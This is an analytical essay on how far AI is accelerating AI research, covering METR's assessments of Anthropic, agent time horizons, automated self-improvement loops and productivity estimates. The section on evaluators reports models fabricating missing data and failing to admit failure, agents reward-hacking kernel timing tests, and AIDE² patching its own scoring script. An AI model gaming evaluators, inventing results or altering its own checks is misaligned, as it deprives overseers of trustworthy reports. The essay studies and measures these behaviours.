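AI agents seem to do worse on real work than on METR's tasks. In November, The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of the research tasks staff give them that would take a person two to four hours. The curve above would predict about 84% on three-hour tasks for a model with a 16-hour horizon. According to METR, part of the reason is that its tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, while most real work depends on earlier conversations and knowledge of the project, and often has no automatic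 test for success.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that this gap undermines forecasts that rely on time horizons. He extended METR's trend using an index of benchmark scores and got a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability for September 2026. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal 80% figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

The multiples probably exaggerate the gap. The 26.7 hours is an extrapolation, and an internal horizon will look short if staff give agents some tasks that are impossible or badly described. Naam discusses both objections, and the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead of the other two companies. His stronger point is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend would predict. If real work lagged behind the benchmarks by a fixed factor, it would reach their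 current level after a few more doublings. A widening gap would mean that the benchmarks are becoming a worse guide to when AI can run a laboratory's projects. Four months of data from one company can't show which of these is happening.

### Scores for AI research as a whole

OpenAI also scores its models on a self-improvement index, on which GPT-5.5 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol 57.9%. The index is more useful for comparing models than for judging how close AI research is to running itself, because a score of 57.9% doesn't mean that AI can do 57.9% of OpenAI's research. A model could also raise its overall score a lot by improving at tasks it already does fairly well. The system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's report on the model's abilities and risks, includes a version of the NanoGPT contest that, according to Prime Intellect, used one chip for less than a day. Tests that small are weak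 evidence of whether a model can manage a training run across a whole data centre.

In June 2026, METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had previously tried could solve. METR could no longer establish an upper limit on the model's abilities from those tests alone, but still thought Mythos 5 was likely unable to fully and reliably automate frontier projects that last several weeks. In September, METR was uncertain about Mythos 5.2 but thought it was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development.

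These verdicts depend heavily on what Anthropic shares. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, its answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one of its staff. METR ran only a few tests itself, over ten working days, and Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it. METR is still a more independent judge than the companies, and it agrees with them that their models can't yet do the whole job.

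### Where people are still needed

| Stage | What AI does | What people still do | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | Suggests next steps within an investigation | Set priorities, divide up compute, end projects | Weak: one test on selected moments, with Claude as the judge |
| Design | Plans experiments on a problem that people supply | Choose the problem and the measure of success | Fair: one strong demonstration, but poor results on designing evaluations |
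| Build | Writes most of the code and reviews all of it | Set goals, check important changes | Strong on quantity, weaker on quality |
| Run | Speeds up code, watches training runs, fixes faults | Step in during longer tasks | Strong for small tests, weak for large training runs |
| Analyse | Finds the causes of faults | Decide which results to trust | Thin, and mostly unfavourable to AI |
| Communicate | Drafts reports, answers technical questions | Correct the reports, agree on what follows from them | Very thin |

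People are therefore still needed mainly for judgement, and higher benchmark scores won't show when that has changed. A better indicator is how often models win in Anthropic's test of next steps when the researcher has already made a strong move, which is currently 20% of the time. If that figure rose to 50%, the models would be matching researchers at their best, at least on small decisions.

For longer projects, a laboratory could randomly assign similar projects to two groups and let staff help the AI agents in only one. If both groups did equally well, the help would no longer be improving the results. OpenAI already records when its researchers intervene, so it has much of what it would need for such a test.

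Testing how well AI chooses research directions would take longer. A laboratory could give its best researchers and an AI system equal compute for projects they each choose. Assessors who didn't know who chose each project would then count the improvements that still worked in the next large model. If the AI's projects did at least as well over several rounds, human research judgement would no longer be a bottleneck. Each round could take months, and a few lucky projects could decide the result. According to Newsroom America, Matt Putz of METR expects it to remain difficult to establish trends on tasks that are hard to verify.

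## Whether the parts work together without supervision

Most of the tests above cover one stage of research at a time. Since 2025, several groups have let AI systems run the whole cycle for days or weeks without intervention: the systems propose changes, test them and decide which to keep. These experiments are tiny compared with the work of a frontier laboratory, but they show how a self-running loop works, and a few test whether the resulting system is better at making the next improvement.

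### The parts of a working loop

All of these loops have the same five parts:

- a proposer, usually a language model, that suggests a change;
- a runner that tries the change out, for example by training a small model with the new code;
- an evaluator that scores the result;
- a memory of past attempts and their scores;
- a rule for keeping or discarding changes.

The simplest example is autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026. A coding agent edits one file of code for training a small language model, then trains the model for five minutes. A program scores how well the model predicts text it hasn't seen. *The Dawn of Autonomous ML* reports that the agent keeps an edit if the score improves and undoes it if the score gets worse.

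That rule can get stuck, because a large improvement sometimes depends on an earlier change that makes things worse. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (*AlphaEvolve*, 2025) therefore keeps a database of programs. A fast Gemini model supplies many ideas, and a stronger one supplies more considered ones. An evolutionary algorithm then chooses which stored programs the models see next.

People usually write the evaluator, as *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes of AlphaEvolve, and this can be most of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months discovering which constraints and scoring rules would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Google DeepMind could set up most experiments in hours when the mathematical problems were already well defined. A loop that runs unattended for a week may therefore depend on a lot of human work beforehand.

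Two other systems rewrite code like their own. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a coding agent that modifies itself. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI that rewrites a research agent.

| System | What the loop could change | What stayed fixed | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
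| AlphaEvolve | A program for a task that people chose | Goal, evaluator, language models | Days for a typical kernel |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's own tools, prompts and working method | Model weights, tests, rule for choosing which agent to modify | 80 rounds in about two weeks |
| autoresearch | One file of training code for a small model | The agent, its instructions, the score, the time limit | About 700 experiments in two days |
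| AIDE² | A research agent's code | Model weights, tasks, budgets, rule for keeping changes, the agent proposing them | 99 proposals in eight days |

### Loops that improve something else

AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication in Gemini, which made that operation 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. It also wrote a program for scheduling jobs in Google's data centres that recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing power worldwide. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so this is a small but real case of AI speeding up the production of its successors.

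The kernel figures also show why a loop needs a steady supply of new targets. A kernel that is 23% faster takes about 19% less time. If that saved 1% of training time, the kernel accounted for only about 5% of it, so even an infinitely fast version would save only about 5%. Repeated 1% cuts would take 69 rounds to halve training time, and people chose what AlphaEvolve worked on in each round. Faster training also doesn't make Gemini better at proposing programs, unless Google uses the saved time to train a stronger model.

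Karpathy's agent kept 20 of its roughly 700 changes. When he applied all 20 to a larger model, the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. He had thought the code was already well tuned. But Kahn (2026), in *'The Karpathy Loop'*, points out that the agent was adjusting a much smaller model rather than itself, so it was no better at research on the second day than on the first.

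Some critics said Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, a family of older methods for tuning AI models automatically. He replied that those methods were far weaker than an agent that can write any code and search the internet. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) compared the two approaches on his task and gives the critics some support. Classical methods found similarly good settings about four times as fast as an agent that edited the code. However, the language models were fairly small, with at most 27 billion parameters. The best result came from combining a language model with a classical method.

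Another Weco agent, Aiden, competed against people in *Parameter Golf*, a public contest in which anyone can submit an improvement. According to a presentation at the conference AI Engineer (2026), Aiden set seven records in about 22 days. The most successful human set three. Aiden ran around 1,300 experiments, or about 186 per record. The contest accepted each record into its shared code, which makes this better evidence than a score that only the developer has seen.

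The closest thing to real model development is A-Evolve-Training, which Chen and colleagues describe in their survey. It ran the whole post-training (the training that follows the basic training on text) of a 30-billion-parameter model. Over several weeks and without human involvement, it proposed changes to the data and methods, launched the runs, read the results and decided what to keep. It scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard and came eighth out of about 4,000. The best human entry scored 0.87.

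Partway through, the system's own development score kept reaching new highs while the external score did not change. The system detected this and began to treat a high development score as a reason to doubt a candidate. This is impressive because people usually have to make that kind of correction. But the system needed the external score to do it, and people had set the goal and the range of permitted changes.

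### Loops that rewrite their own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one simple coding agent. In each round, an agent reads the logs of its test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The modified agent then takes a set of programming tests. If it can still edit code, it joins an archive. The next round can start from any agent in the archive.

Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Among other changes, the agents gave themselves more precise tools for editing files and started making several attempts at a task and choosing the best.

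On the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the run, the gain had looked larger, from 14% to 38%. Nearly a third of that gain disappeared on the full benchmark. Picking the highest of many noisy scores often has this effect, because the top score usually reflects luck as well as ability.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made every modification. That version's agents improved at first, but the gains soon tapered off, while the self-modifying version kept improving. This suggests that the modified agents were better at modifying agents, not just at the tests. That makes sense for a coding agent because rewriting its own code is a programming task. We would have no reason to expect the same of an agent that got better at writing poetry.

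Even among coding agents, the one with the best score may not produce the best descendants. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that guides its search by how productive a whole branch of the agents' family tree is.

The Darwin Gödel Machine used a fixed procedure, written by people, to decide what an agent should improve next. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that procedure editable too. They let agents evolve on two tasks, reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, and then had them build agents for an unrelated task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The evolved agents were still good at producing better agents. Nearly all the benefit came from the part that improves agents, which had acquired a lasting memory and a way of tracking performance.

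This is the clearest evidence from these experiments that a system can get better at improving, as well as at its task. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks and evaluation methods were fixed, that the language models never changed, and that the results don't establish that improvement would speed itself up.

### AIDE² and the ignition test

AIDE² runs one loop inside another. In the inner loop, a research agent gets some code, a score to improve and a fixed budget in dollars. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the research agent's own code. The outer loop keeps a rewrite only if the new research agent does better on private tests that it can't see while it works. The tasks include training models, solving optimization puzzles and improving the harnesses of other agents.

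In eight days, AIDE² kept seven of 99 proposed rewrites, and the average private score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own research agent, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749. Two further runs kept two and four rewrites.

The seven rewrites added an average of 0.011 each. Srikanth and colleagues consider differences of 0.004 to 0.007 small compared with the variation between runs, so one or two of the seven gains may have been luck. Four outside benchmarks are a better guide because they played no part in choosing the rewrites.

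| Benchmark | Original agent | After step 47 | After step 85 | Weco's human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench: optimization contests | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-bench: machine-learning contests | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| WeatherBench 2: improving a weather model | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |
| FML-Bench: machine-learning research code | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |

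The improvement over the original agent is convincing. The advantage over the human-built agent is clear on ALE-Bench, likely on WeatherBench 2, and small enough to be due to chance on the other two benchmarks. Most of the progress had happened by step 47, and the last two rewrites helped noticeably only on ALE-Bench.

The changes are sensible engineering. The original agent always built on its best solution so far, while the final one switches between five strategies and regularly reworks its best solution using a different strategy. Its prompts also contain a short summary instead of the full history. On two of the benchmarks, this made the prompts about 50 times shorter, which leaves more of the budget for experiments. A good programmer might have made the same changes, which fits Clark's view that routine work can add up.

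A better harness may matter less as models improve. With the much stronger Claude Fable 5, the final harness made no clear difference on MLE-bench, though it still helped on ALE-Bench.

AIDE² is less recursive than it sounds, because Weco's human-built agent proposed every rewrite in the main run and the improved research agents never took over that job. To find out whether they could, Srikanth and colleagues ran an "ignition test", in which they put the agent from step 47 in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the human-built agent in the same role. Both had three runs of 50 steps and started from the same research agent.

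The average final scores were almost identical, at 0.780 for the step-47 agent and 0.782 for the human-built one. The step-47 agent got close to its final score in about 20 steps, while the human-built one took about 40, but three runs each are too few to tell whether that was chance. The test had no runs led by the original agent, so it can't show whether the 47 steps made the agent better at making improvements than it was at the start.

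### Tuning the run or changing how the model learns

Most of the gains so far have come from better harnesses, faster kernels or better settings. Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI4AI-Bench* that recursive self-improvement depends more on better training algorithms, because every later model benefits from them, whereas a kernel can't get faster once it uses the chip's full capacity.

Agents were given ten research projects, each with a different training algorithm to improve, and four hours on a high-end chip. Their code was then run from scratch for up to 12 hours, and the resulting models were scored with tests that the agents couldn't run. A score of 0.1 means a model is as good as one from the original algorithm, and 1 is the best score possible in theory.

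The 290 attempts averaged 0.166, and 124 of them made the project worse. Of the 263 submissions whose changes could be classified, 141 only adjusted things like the length of training, the learning rate or which saved version of the model to use. The other 122 changed what the model learns from or how it learns, for example by giving it a different objective. They averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the rest. Stronger systems made such changes more often, so their strength explains part of the difference.

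The agents' caution doesn't look like a permanent limit. Between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, the share of submissions that changed how the model learns rose from 8% to 64%, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196.

The scale also understates progress. On one task, a perfect score would require a model to predict every word of a text with certainty, which is impossible in practice. But some of the best scores came from tricks that a frontier laboratory couldn't reuse. In one project, a model was supposed to learn puzzles by trial and error. The most successful agents instead used a program to find the perfect moves and trained the model to copy them, which only works when a program can already solve the problem.

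### Why the evaluator is the weak point

A researcher interviewed by Der Spiegel (2026) said that if an AI can't evaluate what it has developed, the loop may stop after one cycle. Worse, it could keep going and accumulate changes that only look like improvements.

Chance alone can lead an agent to keep changes that don't help. If an agent tries 700 useless changes and random variation makes 2% of them look useful, it will keep 14 of them. So Karpathy's test on a larger model matters more than the number of changes his agent kept. Luck might explain many of the 20 changes, but it is unlikely to explain an 11% gain on a model the agent had never tuned.

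Chen and colleagues rank evaluators by how trustworthy they are. Formal verifiers, such as programs that check mathematical proofs, are at the top. Test results and the verdicts of other models are in the middle, and a model's unaided opinion of its own work is at the bottom.

AI research needs evaluators from every level of this ranking. A program can check whether a new kernel gives the right answers. Researchers can only guess whether a training method will help a model 100 times larger until somebody trains one. They may never get a clear answer on whether a question is worth a month of computing time.

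Two benchmarks in the survey gave discouraging results. In SoundnessBench, 12 frontier models assessed 1,099 research proposals that expert reviewers had already rated, and the models were consistently too optimistic. SciIntegrity-Bench put seven models in situations where the only correct response was to admit failure, and 34.2% of the time they didn't. When the data they needed was missing, all seven made some up, and they differed only in whether they disclosed it. If an automated research loop used such reports without checking them, its later work would be based on experiments that were never run.

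Reward hacking can also get past an evaluator that runs real code. Srikanth and colleagues asked their agents to write faster kernels, timed each one by itself, and then put the kernels into programs that train models. They counted a kernel as reward hacking if it had seemed more than 2% faster by itself but then crashed or lost over half of its speed-up in the training program. By this measure, the original agent hacked the reward in 55% of cases, the human-built agent in 39%, and the final AIDE² agent in 32%.

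The measure doesn't distinguish deliberate cheating from a kernel that happens to suit the timing test, but either would mislead a laboratory that trusted the test. The fall is encouraging because nobody selected the agents for it. The private tests may explain the fall, since an agent that did well only on the visible score would have gained nothing from them. But there were only 38 cases. Failures fell from 21 to 12, which means almost a third of the final agent's kernels still failed.

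AIDE² also changed part of its own evaluation. One scoring script crashed whenever a single test case failed, and the final agent included a patch that prevented this. Srikanth and colleagues note that the agent could have exploited the broken evaluation but repaired it instead. The repair was useful, but it may have raised the agent's grade. It also shows that the evaluator was less separate from the agent than the design suggests, so a less helpful patch could have been introduced the same way.

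A laboratory with a perfect evaluator might still keep raising its scores on short programming tasks long after its real problem had shifted to projects that take weeks. Chen and colleagues call this frame lock-in and point out that the loop's own measurements can't reveal it, because they all measure progress toward the same goal. A-Evolve-Training could correct a misleading score, but it couldn't have decided that a higher leaderboard rank was no longer the right goal.

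### How errors build up

An agent that is 99% reliable at each step finishes only about 37% of hundred-step projects if it can't fix its own mistakes. If it fixes nine out of ten of them, only one step in 1,000 stays wrong, and it finishes about 90% of the projects (0.999¹⁰⁰).

| Share of mistakes caught | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| 50% | 61% | 0.7% |
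| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

Checking can therefore make up for a lot of unreliability, but a project ten times as long needs a checker that misses only a tenth as many mistakes. This is hard if the model checks its own work. Suppose it can't recognize 30% of its own mistakes, however often it looks. It would complete at most 74% of the 100-step projects and 5% of the 1,000-step ones. A different model, or an experiment that tests the result directly, might catch some of those mistakes.

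The loops in this section avoid most of this problem because a failed attempt sets them back very little. Autoresearch discarded about 97% of its changes and still made progress. It hardly matters how often the proposer is wrong, as long as the evaluator rejects the bad ideas. A mistake can damage later work only if the loop keeps it, because later changes then build on it.

Training a frontier model is more like the long project. A laboratory can't throw away 97% of its main training runs, and a fault in the data may not show up for months. People at OpenAI still often step in during longer tasks, and each time they may be catching an error that would otherwise have spread.

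### From small loops to a frontier model

These experiments are strong evidence that AI systems can already connect the parts of a loop. Where a program can score each result quickly and cheaply, they can run for days or weeks without help and produce gains that carry over to new tasks. Frontier training doesn't allow such quick, cheap scoring. If each of Karpathy's 700 experiments had taken a week, running them one after another would have taken more than 13 years.

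Karpathy expects laboratories to let many agents tune small models and then try the most promising ideas on larger and larger ones. He admits that this is much more complex than his own project, which had only 630 lines of code, but calls it "just engineering". The approach depends on improvements found on small models also working on larger ones. Karpathy's improvements still worked when he doubled the number of layers in the model. But the method that Anthropic's agents found for supervising stronger models didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size the company sells.

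None of these experiments completed the full cycle either. The Darwin Gödel Machine, *Hyperagents* and AIDE² changed the code around a language model but not the model itself. A-Evolve-Training did train a model, but to compete on a leaderboard, not to do the next round of research.

An extended version of the ignition test could settle whether this works. Researchers would let an AI system, A, train a successor, B, including its weights. They would then give A and B the same starting model, code, time and compute, and have each train another successor. People not involved in the work would compare these new successors on hidden tests and at a larger scale. If B's successors were reliably better than A's, B would be better than A at improving AI systems. Repeating the test with B's successor would show whether the gain continued. The researchers would also have to record any help from people,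 including writing the evaluators.

Such a test is difficult because it needs many runs. At the pace of the main AIDE² run, the 300 steps of the ignition test would take 24 days if done one after another, and 300 steps were too few to give an answer. Twenty runs for each agent would take 160 days, although a company with enough chips could do them in parallel. This is feasible with small models. With frontier models, each comparison would require at least two large training runs, so a laboratory would probably notice a change in its rate of progress long before it had a clean experimental result.

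## How much AI has already sped up AI research

If AI already does much of a laboratory's work, research should be moving faster, even if people still make the main decisions. The most thorough check of this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). For eleven weeks, a team equal to about two and a half full-time staff examined Anthropic's internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

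### What METR measured

METR estimates that the capability scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR calculated this acceleration factor from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale.

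METR's data included models that Anthropic hadn't released, each dated to when most of the company's employees could use it. Mowshowitz points out that someone who saw only the public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace.

The estimate also depends on how one analyses the scores. Other reasonable choices gave factors from 1.1 (hardly any acceleration) to 2.9, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. When it included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier results may have understated its progress, which would mean that 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are, which would make 1.4 a poor guide to Anthropic.

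### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

Laboratories train their models with more compute every year, which contributes to progress, but steady growth in compute can't explain an acceleration. If a laboratory triples its training compute each year and its scores rise by 15 points, then another tripling, with methods improving as before, should bring roughly another 15. To gain 29 points through compute, the laboratory would have to increase it much faster. METR saw Anthropic's compute figures and is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, though outsiders can't check this. Researchers may also have had more compute for their experiments, a separate use of the same chips that METR's finding doesn't cover.

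METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, since 80% of the 0.9 increase over the old rate is 0.72. METR calls its guess substantially uncertain, and thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed to the first part of the speed-up, in late 2025.

Anthropic's researchers didn't all credit AI for the apparent speed-up. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, notes that two of the eleven researchers METR quoted mentioned hiring, one as the biggest factor. Another researcher favoured a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted. METR also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life". So the speed-up, if it is real, has happened with people still doing essential work.

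Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. That reason is believable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement, especially for the 80% figure. METR's only compensation was free use of Anthropic's models. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

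### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI dramatically accelerating progress. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if the cause is plausibly AI doing the research rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

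In April 2026 Anthropic estimated that AI was speeding up research by well under a factor of 2. In its August risk report, Anthropic publicly said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less confident private version. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97.

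METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR (2026) had been harsher about the February risk report, finding that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its conclusion. The staff survey Anthropic cited had problems with sample size and framing, and the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

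In early November, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, read the published findings and thought Anthropic had already met it. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Because the policy counts expected acceleration, the statement did not imply that AI had already doubled Anthropic's pace.

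METR's figures don't quite settle whether the two conditions had been met. Total progress was about twice as fast and AI was probably the main cause, which would be enough if the conditions are read loosely. A strict reading requires AI to account for the whole doubling, and its 1.7-fold speedup falls short of that.

### Why researchers' own estimates are unreliable

Another way to check whether AI is the cause is to measure how much more each researcher gets done with it. Researchers' own estimates can be badly wrong. In a 2025 trial, METR randomly chose which tasks open-source developers could use AI for. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower.

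That result is weak evidence about today's tools, and some of the slowdown came from inexperience with AI. METR could not later repeat the trial in the same form because developers had become too reluctant to work without AI. This suggests that the tools had become much more useful, but it also removed the best way to measure how much. A trial will underestimate the benefit if the people who gain most refuse to take part.

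METR (2026) tried using transcripts of its staff's work with coding agents instead. The method divides an estimate of how long the work would have taken without AI by the time people spent on it, counted as the ten-minute windows in which they typed at least one message. If someone typed messages in twelve windows (two hours) and the work would have taken six hours without AI, the estimated speedup is threefold. But the method counts the other four hours as saved even if nobody would have done the work without AI.

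A programmer who used to finish one useful program a day might now finish three more, each worth a tenth as much, which would quadruple output but raise its value by only 30%. In a May 2026 survey that separated speed from value (METR 2026), respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 by March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they remembered the 2025 trial. METR suspects that the highest answers are exaggerated, because an early look at respondents' public work didn't seem to support them.

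Anthropic's staff have reported much larger gains. Their median estimate was a fourfold increase in output in March 2026, and informal reports had reached about twelvefold by the autumn. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions the fourfold figure, citing uncertainty about exactly what staff were asked and how long they spent answering. These doubts are reasonable, since how much more staff produce can differ greatly from how much faster the company could do its research.

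### From eight times the code to researcher uplift

Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code as they did before coding agents. That figure is a count rather than an impression, but coding is only part of research, which also involves thinking, reading, planning experiments and interpreting results. In a July 2026 note, METR's Thomas Kwa tried to estimate from the extra code how much more productive AI has made researchers. The conclusions are his own, and some of his colleagues disagree with them.

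He starts with a standard economic formula, the Cobb-Douglas function:

research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1 − β)

If AI multiplies code output by M and other work stays the same, researcher uplift is M^β, where β is the share of working time that researchers spent on code before AI. If M is 8 and β is one half, the uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

This formula makes an assumption about how well code can substitute for other work, so Kwa also tried a more general formula, in which a higher value of a number σ means that each can more easily replace the other. When σ is low, more of either is of little use without more of the other.

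| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes with σ because two effects nearly cancel. If σ is low, researchers have little use for extra code and spend less time writing it. They would produce eight times as much only if AI made coding extremely fast, which would free many hours for other work. If σ is high, they shift almost all their time to coding, so a much smaller speed-up per hour produces the same amount of code. The close cancellation is partly luck, because the effects cancel best when code output has risen by a factor of about 7.4.

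The extreme case, in which code and other work can't replace each other at all, doesn't fit the data. If researchers used to spend half their time on other work, even instant coding would let them do only twice as much of it. They would then need only twice as much code, not eight times as much.

The estimate is much more sensitive to β, the share of their time that researchers spent coding. Kwa sets it at one half, though he is quite unsure of it. If the share had been 30%, the Cobb-Douglas uplift would be 1.9, and at 70% it would be 4.3. Kwa's main claim, that the uplift is above 2, holds only if coding took up more than a third of researchers' time.

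He also considers the possibility that AI speeds up routine code much more than important code. This lowers the uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7, and his overall estimate is about 2.5. He then lists ways in which it could still be too high:

- **AI may write longer code for the same job.** In the 2025 trial, developers added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it would have been, real output has risen only 4.4-fold, and the uplift is between 1.8 and 2.1.
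- **Much of the code may be barely useful.** Kwa's examples from METR include a tool for drawing the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing a project's whole statistical method for a single check.
- **Researchers may code more than they should.** The model assumes that they divide their time in the way that is best for research, but they might write code because doing it with AI is fun.

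Kwa answers the first objection fairly well. Code per person was 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, when AI already wrote most of it, and then rose to 5.8 and 8 times over the next two quarters, so a switch from human to AI style can't explain much of the later rise. The second objection is harder to answer from a line count. A reader of Kwa's note said they could test more product ideas than before but found good ones about as often.

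Narayanan goes further and argues that delegating tasks to AI, automating a whole process and making faster progress are different things. Many software companies now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they ship products only moderately faster, and the benefit to users is still unclear. He also points out that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. This is a good reason not to infer progress from code output, but the problem largely doesn't apply to METR's index, which measures the finished models.

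### What a doubling would require

Cotra explains that researcher uplift has to be considerably larger than the acceleration it produces, because models improve through more training compute as well as better methods. If better methods normally account for two thirds of progress, and compute keeps growing as before, methods must improve 2.5 times as fast for total progress to double, or three times as fast if they account for only half.

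Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If these matter equally and only the work speeds up, the speedup in work (the uplift) must be the square of the speedup in finding methods. Cotra uses a two- to threefold speedup in finding methods, which requires a four- to ninefold uplift. Faster research also uses up the easier improvements sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra roughly estimates that a tenfold uplift is needed by now, which is close to what Anthropic's staff report.

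The same calculation can be done in reverse, starting from Kwa's uplift of 2.5. If methods supply two thirds of progress, they would improve 1.6 times as fast with that uplift, and total progress would be about 1.4 times as fast. Reaching the 1.7 that METR's figures imply would require an uplift of about 4.2, even before allowing for harder problems. The code figures from spring 2026 are therefore too low to explain METR's estimate for the autumn. Newer models may explain the difference, as may help with work other than coding, which Kwa left out. Or AI may account for less than 80% of the acceleration.

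Few people had expected an effect this large. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. METR's implied figure for AI alone exceeds 1 by two to five times as much as his prediction did. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), the median expert gave a threefold acceleration by 2029 a 20% chance, and superforecasters gave it 8%. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project had thought a speed-up as large as the current one was very unlikely so soon.

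Mowshowitz was surprised that others were surprised, since Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times only six weeks earlier. But the fact that so many informed people thought the result unlikely is a reason to look for other explanations.

### A new trend, a one-off change or a measurement effect

METR's estimate comes from fitting one straight line to the scores before October 2025 and a steeper one to the scores after it. If AI is the main cause of the steeper trend, the trend should last as long as AI keeps improving, and might get even steeper. The effect of a one-off change would fade, or at least not compound.

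Mythos is the obvious candidate for a one-off step because it belonged to a new tier of larger models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that progress might slow again after Mythos if Anthropic used an unusual amount of compute to train it. METR's finding about compute is evidence against this, but dprkay thinks METR may have meant only that compute hadn't grown faster over the period as a whole. In that case, a single large training run would still be possible.

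dprkay had a Claude model redraw METR's chart with a jump at Mythos. The trend after the jump was still 1.63 times as steep as before, or 1.69 times if the new trend began ten weeks later. Because these versions use only the few published scores, they are rough. They do suggest that a jump could explain part of the acceleration but not all of it.

The LessWrong writer nostalgebraist proposes a different one-off cause, which is that Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale training in step-by-step reasoning a year later than OpenAI. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced this training. Anthropic's models showed a similar change only in late 2025. The delay would also explain why the factor falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers, because OpenAI's earlier acceleration is already part of the combined trend.

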